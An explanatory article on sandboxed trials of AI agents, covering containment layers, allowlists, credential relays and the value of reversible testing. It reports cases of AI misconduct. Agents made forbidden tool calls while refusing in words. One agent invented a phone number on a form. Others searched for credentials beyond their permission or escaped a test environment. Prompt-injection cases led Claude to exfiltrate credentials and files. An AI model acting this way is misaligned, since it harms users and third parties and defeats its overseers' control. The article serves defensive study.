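# Sandboxed deployment of AI agents: testing consequential decisions where harm can be contained and reversed

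## What is a sandboxed deployment of an AI agent?

A sandboxed deployment of an AI agent is a trial in which an AI system makes decisions that affect files, money, accounts or people, within limits meant to keep any harm small and repairable. Developers, researchers and companies run these trials to see how an agent uses authority before giving it more.

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a request in a fixed format, such as an instruction to pay a given sum to a given account. A separate program carries out the request and gives the result back to the model as text, and the model continues from there. Each action carried out this way, such as editing a file, sending an email or making a payment, is a *tool call*.

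The surrounding program carries out the model's requests, so testers can choose where each one goes. A request to pay £40 can go to a bank, to a copy of the payment system or nowhere, and the model can receive the same text back in every case.

A *sandbox* is a monitored environment that limits and records the effects of an agent's actions. The *boundary* is everything that separates the sandbox from the outside: the isolation of the machine, the network rules, the agent's credentials (passwords and access keys), the spending limits and the people who check its work. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives a narrower, technical definition, in which each component runs with a restricted view of the files, limited network access and only the credentials it has been explicitly granted. It also warns that the protection is incomplete if even one tool can reach an unrestricted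 command line or communicate through an unfiltered channel. Some developers therefore put the whole agent inside one sandbox instead of confining each tool separately.

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds, with tools to read orders, change records, pay refunds and email customers. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy, pays back £40, marks the order as refunded and replies to the customer. Staff see this only afterwards, if at all. Most of the mistakes the agent could make are mundane, such as paying twice or refusing a valid claim. But the same tools would also let it email one customer's address to another or pay a fraudster with a convincing story.

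### Benchmarks, simulators and ordinary use

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use the word "sandbox" for simulators, supervised trials and digital twins (virtual models linked to a physical object by live data). They add that the shared name gives a reviewer little basis for judging the evidence.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For the refund agent, it could be 500 written complaints, each with the correct decision attached. The scores allow a fair comparison between two models, but the agent's answer to one complaint doesn't affect the next. In a sandbox, a refund the agent pays in the morning reduces the account balance for the afternoon. The two overlap, since newer benchmarks for agents run inside a sandbox and score the state the agent leaves it in.

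A simulator is an imitation of the world in which a system can act. It allows inexpensive, repeatable experiments, but Singh and colleagues stress that these cannot establish anything about the real world until someone has checked the simulator against it. A sandbox may contain a simulator, but it may also contain real customers.

Ordinary production use is harder to distinguish from a sandboxed deployment, because many agents at work today also run in sandboxes. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) describes coding agents with access to a computer's command line, many of which show the user that they are running in an isolated environment. That isolation protects the user's machine, but nobody set up the session to answer a question about the agent, and it may leave no record that could help answer one. A sandboxed deployment needs both isolation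 and a question to answer, so a well-logged release without isolation doesn't qualify either.

### From imitated tools to real customers

The refund agent can face its first cracked kettle in very different surroundings. The table runs from the least real to the most.

| Setting | What is real | Who could come to harm | What testers can reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools imitated by a model | Only the agent's choices | Nobody, through the tools | Everything, by starting again |
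| Self-hosted copy of the shop | A working website and database, with invented orders | Nobody, unless the copy has a way out | Everything, from a snapshot (a saved copy of the system's state) |
| Real software on a closed network | The shop's own programs, mail server and permissions | Outsiders, if the network has a gap; customers, if testers loaded real data | The machines, but nothing that got out |
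| Real customers with a spending cap | Customers, money and emails | Customers, and the shop up to its cap | Records, and some payments by recovering the money; no emails |
| Limited internal use | The company's daily work, with staff's own access | Staff, the company and the customers whose records staff handle | Whatever ordinary backups and corrections can reach |

The simplest kind of sandbox uses a second language model in place of working software. This model reads each tool call the agent makes and writes a plausible reply, such as a payment confirmation with a reference number. Testers can add a new tool by describing it in a sentence, so they can try many situations quickly. But with no database to record the state of each order, the second model may report the same order as refunded at one moment and unpaid the next. It is then hard to tell whether an error came from the agent or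 the simulation.

A self-hosted copy solves that problem because a real database stores the accounts. Singh and colleagues cite two widely used examples, WebArena, which supplies working web applications that testers run on their own machines, and ToolSandbox, whose tools keep the changes made by earlier calls. More elaborate copies include several users. In *WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents that act on behalf of different users, each imaginary user has a workspace with files, a personal database, specific tool permissions and, if the task requires them, records of consents, approvals or budgets. Testers could use such an environment to see how a refund agent responds when a customer's own agent argues for the refund.

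A more realistic test runs real software on a closed network. Testers install the same programs that the shop uses, at the same versions and with the same permissions, on machines with few or no routes to the outside. Payments and emails go to stand-in services. The agent meets real bugs and real passwords, so the test can be dangerous even without customers. Singh and colleagues, writing mainly about robots and industrial plant, argue that digital containment becomes essential once a test includes production interfaces and reachable services. With a stray credential, an agent can act on systems outside the test even though everything it was supposed to control is an imitation. A more realistic test is therefore not always riskier for outsiders. A mock shop on a machine with an open internet connection can be more dangerous than a careful trial with fifty customers.

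These three settings are *simulated tests*, in which the agent's decisions do not affect real money or customers. The other two are *live tests*, in which its actions affect real money, accounts or people within set limits. In a capped trial, the shop might send the agent one refund request in a hundred, let it refund up to £50 per case and £500 per day, and keep a member of staff ready to stop it. The spending caps limit financial loss, but they would not prevent other harms, such as an email that reveals somebody's address.

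Limited internal use is the closest of the five to production, although it looks less risky because only the company's own staff deal with the agent. The support team uses the agent on whatever arrives that day, not on tasks written or cases selected for a test, and the agent often works with the access the team already has. It is still a sandbox because the company limits who may use the agent, records what it does, and gives someone the power to end the trial.

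The same action by an agent can have different consequences at different stages of testing. A tool call that pays £40 only alters a row in a database in the self-hosted copy, but it moves money in the capped trial. Singh and colleagues make the equivalent point about a robot, where a delayed message corrupts a simulation at one stage and reaches a powered motor at the next. They ask testers to state, at every move between stages, which new assumption they are testing and which controls they have added for it. Testers still need the artificial stages after they reach the realistic ones, because fifty customers in a week may never submit a forged receipt, while testers with a copy of the shop can submit one every minute.

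### An eight-part definition

Singh and colleagues define an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment that supports the testing of an AI system under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. The environment can be a simulation or a supervised piece of the real world. The definition leaves out any setting that lacks a meaningful boundary or produces no evidence. They write it as

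S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Their own example is a warehouse robot with a real gripper and a modelled warehouse. The letters for the refund agent in its capped trial are as follows.

- **U, the system under test.** The language model at a fixed version, its written instructions, the four tools and the program that connects them. If the shop swaps the model halfway through, it has two trials.
- **E, the environment.** The shop, its order database, the payment provider and the customers who write in. Where a second model imitates the tools, that model belongs to E, and its errors are errors in the test.
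- **B, the boundary.** Credentials that open the refund account and no other, the £50 and £500 limits, the network rules, and a person's approval for anything larger.
- **C, the inputs that testers control.** Which requests go to the agent, and any trouble they add on purpose, such as a forged receipt or a payment system that answers late. C is the whole space of cases that testers could set up, and the authors keep it distinct from the smaller set that they actually ran.
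- **M, the monitoring.** A log of every tool call, with the balance before and after.
- **I, the means of intervention.** A switch that freezes payments and a member of staff who can withdraw the credentials. For robots, the authors warn that a stop command which waits in the same blocked queue as everything else gives no independent protection. A refund switch that works only by sending the agent a message has the same flaw.
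- **A, the preserved evidence.** The logs, together with the model version, the refund policy in force that week and a note of who approved what.
- **R, the residual risk.** Whatever can still get across the boundary despite the controls: the misdirected email, the customer whom the agent wrongly turned away, the fraud that no tester thought to try.

Monitoring (M) happens during the trial, while the evidence (A) is what an outsider can examine a year later. If the shop kept a perfect log but overwrote its refund policy, nobody could tell a wrong refund from a right one. *WeClawArena* applies a strict standard and excludes runs with missing logs or a broken chain of evidence from its totals. It reports a failed attack as "success not observed" unless the record contains an explicit refusal or shows that a control worked, so an agent gets no credit for resisting an attack it never noticed.

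The eight letters are useful mostly as a checklist, and they fit software agents well even though the framework centres on machines that move. People are harder to place. Customers sit in E, but they also supply inputs and suffer the harm. The employee who approves large refunds is both part of the boundary and a means of intervention. Singh and colleagues list this among their open problems, noting that human operators can mask failures or become part of the safety mechanism without anyone representing them as such. Suppose the support team quietly corrects the agent's worst decisions each evening. The shop's month-end accounts then reflect the combined work of the agent and the team, and a manager who credits the results to the agent alone will give it too much authority. Singh and colleagues guard against this kind of mistake with a rule that a claim about deployment can be no stronger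 than the weakest piece of evidence it needs.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "sandbox" and the basic technique come from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles that engineers still use. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Their glossary also defines confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data without letting it release them. The refund agent poses this problem because it has to read addresses without spreading them. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues found a way to contain untrusted software inside a larger program with less computing overhead. They loaded the software into its own portion of memory and rewrote its code to keep it there.

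Wahbe's work popularised the term "sandbox" in security, but its meaning soon became unclear. Maass and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, collected 101 candidate papers from five leading conferences. Only 49 used the word, and only 14 of those defined it clearly enough to classify. They defined a sandbox as an encapsulation mechanism that imposes a security policy on software components. They chose "encapsulation" over "isolation" because a component in a sandbox usually has to cooperate with things outside it to be useful. A refund agent with no access to orders, for example, would be safe but unable to do its job. They also explain that sandboxes are attractive because people can vet a relatively simple sandbox instead of the very complicated program inside it. This is even more attractive for language models, because nobody can read their inner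 workings line by line.

A second line of thought started from AI systems far more capable than any that existed at the time. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and reviewed ways of controlling it. The paper concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A follow-up, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), pointed out that even a perfectly confined AI still affects the world through its answers. It mentions informal games in which one person played the Oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it, and succeeded surprisingly often. Present-day agents also act on the world directly. The refund agent needs a payment tool to do its job, whereas an Oracle would not be given one. The worry about answers still applies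 to the refund agent, because a member of staff who approves large refunds relies on what the agent writes.

The idea of a sandbox as a live trial with real customers comes from financial regulators. In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed a "safe space" where firms could test new products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. In one of its examples, which resembles an agent trial today, a firm offers automated investment advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers review each piece of advice before any transaction goes through. The FCA also envisioned a "virtual sandbox", in which firms would test on data without entering the market, and considered requiring informed consent from customers, as in clinical trials.

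The scheme opened for applications in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied in the first two rounds, the regulator accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were testing by the time of the report. Restricted licences limited most start-ups to the volumes in their test plans. In many trials that sent money abroad through digital currencies, the firm had to guarantee a full refund if the funds went missing. Every firm also needed a plan for closing its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm used its plan because it had too few customers.

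A security sandbox removes permissions that a program would otherwise have, while the FCA's financial sandbox allowed firms to do something on a small scale that they could not yet do on a large one. A capped trial of the refund agent does both. The European Union has since included regulatory sandboxes in its AI Act. Singh and colleagues caution that a place in one shows that a supervised process took place but does not by itself validate the technology.

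## Why test agents on decisions with consequences, and what speaks against it?

What a language model says it would do is a poor guide to its tool calls, though asking it takes far less effort than letting it act. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira (*Mind the GAP*, 2026) measured the difference by giving six leading models imitation tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They asked the models to misuse the tools, for example by collecting the records of patients in a drug trial.

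Each field had seven improper requests. Five used a known jailbreak technique, which is wording meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, and the other two were direct. The model's standing instructions were neutral in one version, told it to check that each action was authorised in another, and urged it to use its tools freely in a third. Some requests named the tool and others only described the goal. In some runs, a separate program logged or blocked forbidden calls. The pair ran every combination three times, with some legitimate requests as a control, and collected 17,420 usable results for about $120 in fees.

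Fixed rules scored the tool calls, and a search for set phrases scored the final reply. A run counts as a "GAP" case if the reply refuses the request and contains none of the planted personal data, but the model attempted a forbidden call. GPT-5.2 did this most. Under the instructions that encouraged tool use, it attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs where it refused in words, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The safety reminder helped all six models, but each still produced some of the 219 remaining GAP cases.

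Sonnet also looked much safer overall, mostly because it often didn't call any tools. Under neutral instructions, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool call in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

The tool calls came before the final reply, so in some GAP cases the model may have fetched the data, recognised what it was and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira count these as violations because in a real system the query would already have gone through. That standard is fair when the tool call makes a payment, but rather harsh when it only looks up data.

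Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat still refuse it when they have tools. They gave each of five openly available models 384 harmful requests, in chat and again with tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% (Command R 7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. The versions with tools also named the tool to use, so the different wording may explain part of the result.

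Neither experiment had real consequences. They are good evidence that testers should give a model tools, but imitations were enough to show that. The case for real consequences depends more on situations that nobody thought to imitate. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help earlier when it could not find some credentials. Apple approved the app, so a test that scored only the outcome would have recorded a success. The team learned about the invented number from the logs. They had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to make the number up.

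### Errors over long tasks

An agent that works for hours has many chances to go wrong. If each step has a probability *e* of containing an error, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and errors are independent, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts from the same observation that a small risk at each step becomes a large one over a long task, and proposes a way for agents to return to an earlier state.

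Real agents can do better than the formula predicts if they notice and fix their mistakes, or worse if one error causes another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual review of failed runs on three benchmarks for agents. The reviewers estimated that earlier mistakes had contributed to later ones in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores described in text). They caution that whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement.

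The refund agent might misread the shop's policy on Monday, save the misreading as a note and rely on it for the rest of the week. A benchmark that tests each complaint separately would not reveal this. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research, describes the same mechanism, in which a model's flawed intermediate work becomes input to its next decision. To find such faults, testers have to run a sandbox long enough for an early mistake to affect later decisions.

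### What a reversible trial is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of learning before an irreversible step, for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its value intact is still uncertain. Because a valley can still be dammed next year but can't be restored once flooded, waiting has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, if better information is coming. Henry developed the idea in the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

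The same reasoning applies to the release of an agent. In the following illustration, all the numbers are invented. A released agent turns out well with probability 0.9 and gains its owner 10. With probability 0.1 it turns out badly and loses 200. Releasing it at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11,

so the owner would do better to leave it on the shelf, which is worth 0. A free and perfect test would change the answer to 9, since the owner would release only good agents. That 9 is the quasi-option value here.

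Real trials cost something and miss things. Suppose that a trial costs 1 and catches a bad agent with probability *d*, and that the owner releases any agent that passes. The plan is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 200 − 1 = 20d − 12.

At a detection probability of 0.8 this comes to +4. At 0.6 it is zero, and below that the owner would do better not to release the agent. At 0.3, for example, it is −6, which is worse than doing nothing but still much better than the −11 from releasing the agent untested.

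The calculation assumes that the trial does no harm and never rejects a good agent. If it rejects a good agent with probability *f*, the net benefit falls from 4 to 4 − 9f, which stays positive until the trial rejects about 44% of good agents. The case for a trial depends more heavily on how well it contains harm. If a bad agent does 40 worth of damage before anyone stops it, a fifth of what it would do after release, the expected harm is 0.1 × 40 = 4, which cancels the whole benefit.

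Waiting is not always right, even when it has positive value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue in *Quasi-Option Value* that it can be best to develop land now, even though development is irreversible, if the immediate benefits are large enough. Similarly, an owner with a very useful agent and a small possible loss could reasonably skip the trial.

### People who never agreed to take part

The owner's calculation leaves out other people, such as customers in a capped trial or strangers the agent contacts, who may bear some of the risk without having accepted it. The blog AI Weirdness argues that an agent able to email real people "isn't sandboxed anymore". At Christmas 2025, AI Village, a public project that gives agents open-ended goals, asked its agents to perform random acts of kindness. One of them sent an unsolicited email to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, who was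 furious. According to Gizmodo, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith acknowledged Pike's bad experience but defended the experiment for what it revealed about how agents pursue such goals. The experiment may have been informative, but Pike had not asked for that information.

Testers could respond to this objection by asking people for consent first. The EU AI Act allows companies to test high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, under real-world conditions (*Article 60*), but requires participants' informed consent (*Article 61*). People can refuse, withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and ask the company to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category, but a shop could voluntarily adopt the same terms and have a human handle the requests of customers who refuse.

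Testers can get consent only from people they can identify in advance, which leaves out someone who receives another customer's address by mistake, or an outside reviewer who has to deal with what the agent produces. Kapoor and colleagues stopped both of their practice runs before submission so as not to add to Apple's review queue, and they told Apple's security team about the results four weeks before publication. A more reliable way to protect bystanders is to let the agent contact only people who have opted in, and to check afterwards that it contacted no one else. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of how agents misbehave when ordinary errors interrupt their work, reports such a check. The researchers audited every outbound connection and found no unauthorised contact with third parties, though they did this only after peer reviewers prompted them.

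A lawyer might reply that people who are harmed can seek compensation. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) takes roughly this view when it discusses whether third parties must know that they are dealing with an AI agent, treating disclosure mainly as a help to the market and actual harm as a problem for product liability. This seems adequate for a business that trades with agents and can price in a few bad orders. It does less for a private person because, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) observe in *Can You Undo It?*, an action may hurt people before any compensation arrives. For example, a customer who needs £40 for groceries on Tuesday may have to go without if the money comes on Friday.

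### When a clean result misleads

A trial that finds no faults can leave its owner more confident than the evidence allows, sometimes because the trial was too small. If a fault affects one case in a hundred, the probability that it doesn't appear in fifty cases is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The shop would need 92 cases for a 60% chance of encountering the fault, which was the break-even chance in the earlier example, and 161 cases for an 80% chance. These figures assume that the cases are independent and that staff recognise the fault when they see it.

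Another cause is a difference between the agent tested and the agent released. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety reminder and in 16% with the encouragement to use tools, though only a few sentences of instruction had changed. A shop that tested an agent with cautious instructions and then rewrote them to make it more helpful would be releasing a combination of model and instructions it had never tested. An agent may also behave better because it recognises the test.

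A clean result is still informative. In the example with a detection probability of 0.8, a pass reduces the probability that the agent is bad from 10% to about 2%. With a gain of 10, that justifies release if the possible loss is 200, but not if it is above 450. Owners can guard against false assurance by recording before the trial how large a fault it could miss, and by limiting the agent's authority accordingly.

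### Tests that remove the safeguards

Developers often switch off a model's safety restrictions during a test to see everything it can do. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), a report for CNN, compares this with research on dangerous viruses, which follows strict rules against leaks, and notes that no such rules exist for AI agents. The report followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. In such a case, the test creates a danger that ordinary use of the same model might not.

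Yet some questions are hard to answer in any other way. If a model declines to attempt a break-in, testers still don't know whether it could have succeeded. They would then underestimate what happens when a determined user talks it out of its restrictions. Stricter isolation can reduce the danger. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that companies should sandbox the models they test more aggressively, which might mean that engineers travel to a data centre and plug in directly. She also wanted a manual way to cut off the network.

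Her advice suits simulated tests, where the agent needs nothing from outside. It cannot work for a live trial, which must have some connection to real customers. A live trial is better run with every safeguard that the released product will have. Removing them would endanger customers. Instructions alone strongly affected GPT-5.2, so removing the safeguards would also mean testing a different agent from the one released.

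### Could a simulation teach as much?

The GAP study is itself a good argument for staying with simulation. It produced thousands of results, involved no real personal data and cost about $120. The App Store trial cost about $1,000, took ten days and produced one run. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such trials are hard to repeat and cannot be used to rank models.

Fisher and Hanemann's distinction between "independent" and "dependent" learning helps to decide between the two. Learning is independent if information about the land arrives whether or not anyone develops it, as Arrow and Fisher had assumed. It is dependent if only development produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill a well to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, although how much depends on how quickly the information comes. Fisher and Hanemann thought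 that people often assumed dependent learning too readily. For example, biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone felling the trees.

Testers can use a copy of the shop to find out whether the agent pays twice, misreads the policy or believes a forged receipt. They can't easily use it to learn how real fraudsters adapt once they realise that software is approving their claims. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge a similar limit in their own work. Their simulated tools handed over data with no login checks or usage limits, and such obstacles might change what a model does. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers can train a model on any task precise enough to score automatically, so good results on such tasks may not carry over to messier work.

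Cost can also lead testers to use live systems instead of simulations. *Agent Meltdowns* let agents use the real internet partly because hosting a copy of it was unaffordable. For the refund agent, it would be sensible to learn as much as possible from the copy of the shop first, then run a live trial only large enough to answer the remaining questions. If testers learn most of what they can from the first fifty customers, adding five hundred more would expose those customers to risk for very little information.

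### Containment as a reason for wider access

A sandbox may also encourage its owner to give agents more authority than before. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explained a developer's reasoning. It divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage, or *blast radius*, grows as agents gain abilities and access. The benefits lost by not using capable agents also grow, so Anthropic concludes that the balance strongly favours adoption, provided that the products can be made safe. It proposes to do this by capping the blast radius.

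Anthropic's history gives the objection some force. The company writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It also says that a tight boundary allows people to relax their oversight. Critics fear that containment will replace oversight in this way, although that oversight may not have been worth much, since users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw. The same reasoning can also lead to restraint, as when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high.

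The GAP study shows why the risk that an agent will attempt a harmful action should be treated separately from the damage that action could do. Blocking forbidden calls reduced the amount of personal data that reached users, but it had no detectable effect on how often models attempted the calls.

The weak point is the word "bounded". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent fails on 1% of days. A contained failure costs £500, a failure that escapes costs £1 million, and the boundary holds in 999 failures out of 1,000. The expected loss per day is

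0.01 × (0.999 × £500 + 0.001 × £1,000,000) ≈ £15.

About two-thirds of that comes from the one failure in a thousand that escapes the boundary. An owner who looks only at the £500 cap would put the figure at £5. The boundary's failure rate is also the hardest number to estimate, and it may change. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, so escapes could become more likely even as failures become less likely.

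Owners can answer the objection only by giving an agent no more access than they have tested. If the refund agent does well with a cap of £500 a day, the shop has learned something about how it handles small refunds. Raising the cap to £50,000 would multiply the possible loss by a hundred and attract fraudsters who had no reason to target the trial.

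## How is an agent's reach limited during a test?

Spending caps can't prevent every kind of harm, so testers also limit the computer an agent uses and its connections, keys and money. Each limit blocks particular routes out of the sandbox, but usually reduces speed, realism or visibility.

### Limits on the machine

The lightest limit is a rule the operating system enforces on a single running program, or *process*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works on the user's own computer and can apply such rules to the commands it runs. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, those commands can by default change files only in the folder where the agent is working, and need the user's approval before they contact a new website. The same rules apply to any program a command starts.

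Process restrictions add very little delay because no separate machine has to start, but they let commands read most of the user's files, including those that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access. They also don't cover the agent's other tools. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Testers should change that setting so that the program stops instead.

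A *container* gives a group of processes their own files, their own network connection and a fixed share of memory and computing power. Testers can install the shop's real programs in one and start dozens of identical copies. Inspect, open-source test software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), creates a separate sandbox for every task, as AISI's *Sandboxing* explains. By default, Inspect also prevents containers from writing to folders on the host machine, because an agent could use that access to change the conditions of later tests.

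A container's weak point is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or use the network. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a flaw in it could expose that machine and all its other containers. gVisor, an open-source program, reduces this risk by placing a second kernel layer between the container and the host. This layer handles most requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. It slows down programs that make many requests, and some software doesn't run on it.

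Testers can't assume that this extra layer is present. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, from the non-profit research organisation METR, describes Hawk, the platform METR uses to test AI models. At Hawk's standard level, a container can run directly on the host's kernel unless the task or the operator specifies stronger isolation. The strict level adds gVisor or a virtual machine automatically.

A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that puts each coding agent in a small virtual machine, where it can't see the host's processes or any files the user hasn't shared. This protects the host better than a container does, but only from what runs inside the virtual machine. Some of the agent's tools may be separate programs on the host, and Docker tells users to treat those as trusted.

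Virtual machines take longer to start, use more memory and can behave oddly. Some of Hawk's strict machines have no service to keep their clocks accurate. In one configuration with internet access, a check for open ports (the numbered entry points to a computer's network services) reports every port on the other computer as open, even those that are closed. Such quirks would spoil a test of whether an agent can diagnose a network fault, and an observant agent might conclude from them that it is being tested.

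### What an allowlist entry permits

Even the strongest virtual machine can't prevent leaks if the agent can send data anywhere on the internet. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent under an attacker's control could use unrestricted network access to send out private files, or unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

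Hawk starts with no internet connection, and testers add the sites a task needs to an *allowlist*, the list of outside destinations the agent may contact. Anthropic's experience with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, showed how much a single entry can permit. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them, but those servers also accept file uploads to any Anthropic account. An outsider reported that a file with hidden instructions could lead Claude to upload the user's other documents to an attacker's account. The network filter let the upload through because its destination was on the list.

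Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on a list of allowed destinations as permission to use every function available at that address, rather than thinking of the list as a filter on destinations, as it had before. As a fix, it added a checkpoint that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, a temporary credential.

METR takes a similar approach with a *proxy*, a relay outside the sandbox that handles the agent's web traffic. For most sites on the list, Hawk's proxy lets the agent fetch material but not upload it. For instance, the agent can copy code from GitHub but can't add any. Testers can allow other requests individually, specifying the kind of request and the part of the site. METR cautions that even a request to fetch a page can carry some information out.

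These rules also make the test less realistic. Programs that ignore the proxy can't reach the listed sites, and browsers can't open encrypted pages through it. An agent may fail a task because of the network rules rather than its own limitations. Cutting the connection entirely would avoid these complications, but after the incidents of 2026 people disagreed about when testers should do so.

### Keys and spending limits

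An agent can't leak credentials it can't access. In February 2026, during an exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a ready-made list of instructions. The list mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes didn't help, because the request appeared to come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the connection.

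Agents still need to use accounts, so developers keep the account credentials in a relay. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the agent signs in to a relay with a restricted credential. The relay checks what the agent is sending and where, then attaches the real GitHub credential. This prevents theft of the real credential but not misuse of the account, since the agent can still do anything the relay approves.

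In real offices, passwords turn up in old files and messages, where an agent could find and use them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Testers can't observe this behavior in a sandbox with no credentials to find, but they could plant fake ones that open nothing and record any attempt to use them.

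Spending limits reduce the damage from actions that the agent does have permission to take. The payment system should enforce the refund agent's cap of £500 a day, because an agent can misread or ignore a written instruction. If the agent applies a wrong policy for *t* days before anyone notices, the shop could still lose £500 × t, or £6,000 after twelve days. A cap of *T* on the whole trial would limit the loss to

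L = min(£500 × t, T).

With T at £3,000, the payments would stop after six days even if nobody was watching. An hourly limit on emails similarly gives staff time to intervene before the agent has written to every customer. But caps can conceal the size of a problem. If the agent reaches its refund limit at noon, nobody learns how much it would have paid by evening unless the log includes the refunds the cap blocked.

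Technical limits can also distort a test. By default, Inspect keeps only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and still reports the command as successful, so an agent that lists the shop's orders could miss the oldest ones without knowing it. Inspect may also retry a command that takes too long. AISI tells testers to switch this off where a repeat could change the outcome, because the test software could pay a refund twice and testers would blame the agent.

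### Watching from outside and clearing up

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, so the log should be somewhere the agent can't reach. Hawk's proxy logs the requests it forwards and the rule that allowed each one, although METR warns that some records may be lost.

Stronger isolation can make this kind of monitoring harder. Companies that considered Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor the agent. The software ran on the employee's computer, where the virtual machine appeared as a single closed process. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The refund agent is easier to watch because its payments and emails pass through systems outside the sandbox, where staff can see them as they happen.

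After a run, testers usually destroy the environment. Inspect deletes its containers automatically when a task ends, though an interrupted run can leave some behind that testers must remove by hand. Destroying the environment stops one run's damage from affecting the next. It also removes any hidden instructions that an attacker has left in the agent's saved notes, which the agent would otherwise reload every time it starts. Neither destroying the environment nor restoring it from a snapshot can recall an email the agent has sent.

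Frequent resets prevent testers from seeing problems that develop slowly, such as the effects of a policy the agent misread and saved in its notes. Resets also destroy evidence unless someone copies it first. A checklist from AI Engineer therefore includes specifying what will survive a reset. In its example, testers keep one selected output and a short audit record and destroy the rest.

### Why Inspect keeps the model outside the sandbox

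AISI released a set of sandboxing tools for Inspect in August 2025. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three separate choices. *Tooling* isolation covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. *Host* isolation stops the model from breaking out of the sandbox or damaging the host machine. *Network* isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet.

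Testers who set each limit separately can be strict where a task is dangerous without making everything else harder. The refund agent has four fixed tools and can't run its own code, so an ordinary container may be enough, but it needs a narrow route to the payment provider. An agent that looks for security flaws in an imitation bank has to run whatever code it writes, so it needs a virtual machine with no route to the outside. The toolkit includes one extension for simple groups of containers, another for larger and more complex environments, and a third that provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI has helped METR, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to adopt it.

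The language model runs outside the sandbox, and Inspect passes the model's commands in and the results back. Everything that happens inside therefore starts with a command that testers can record or refuse. AISI's *Extensions* describes how testers can require a person's approval for every tool call or only for selected calls, or leave the decision to a program.

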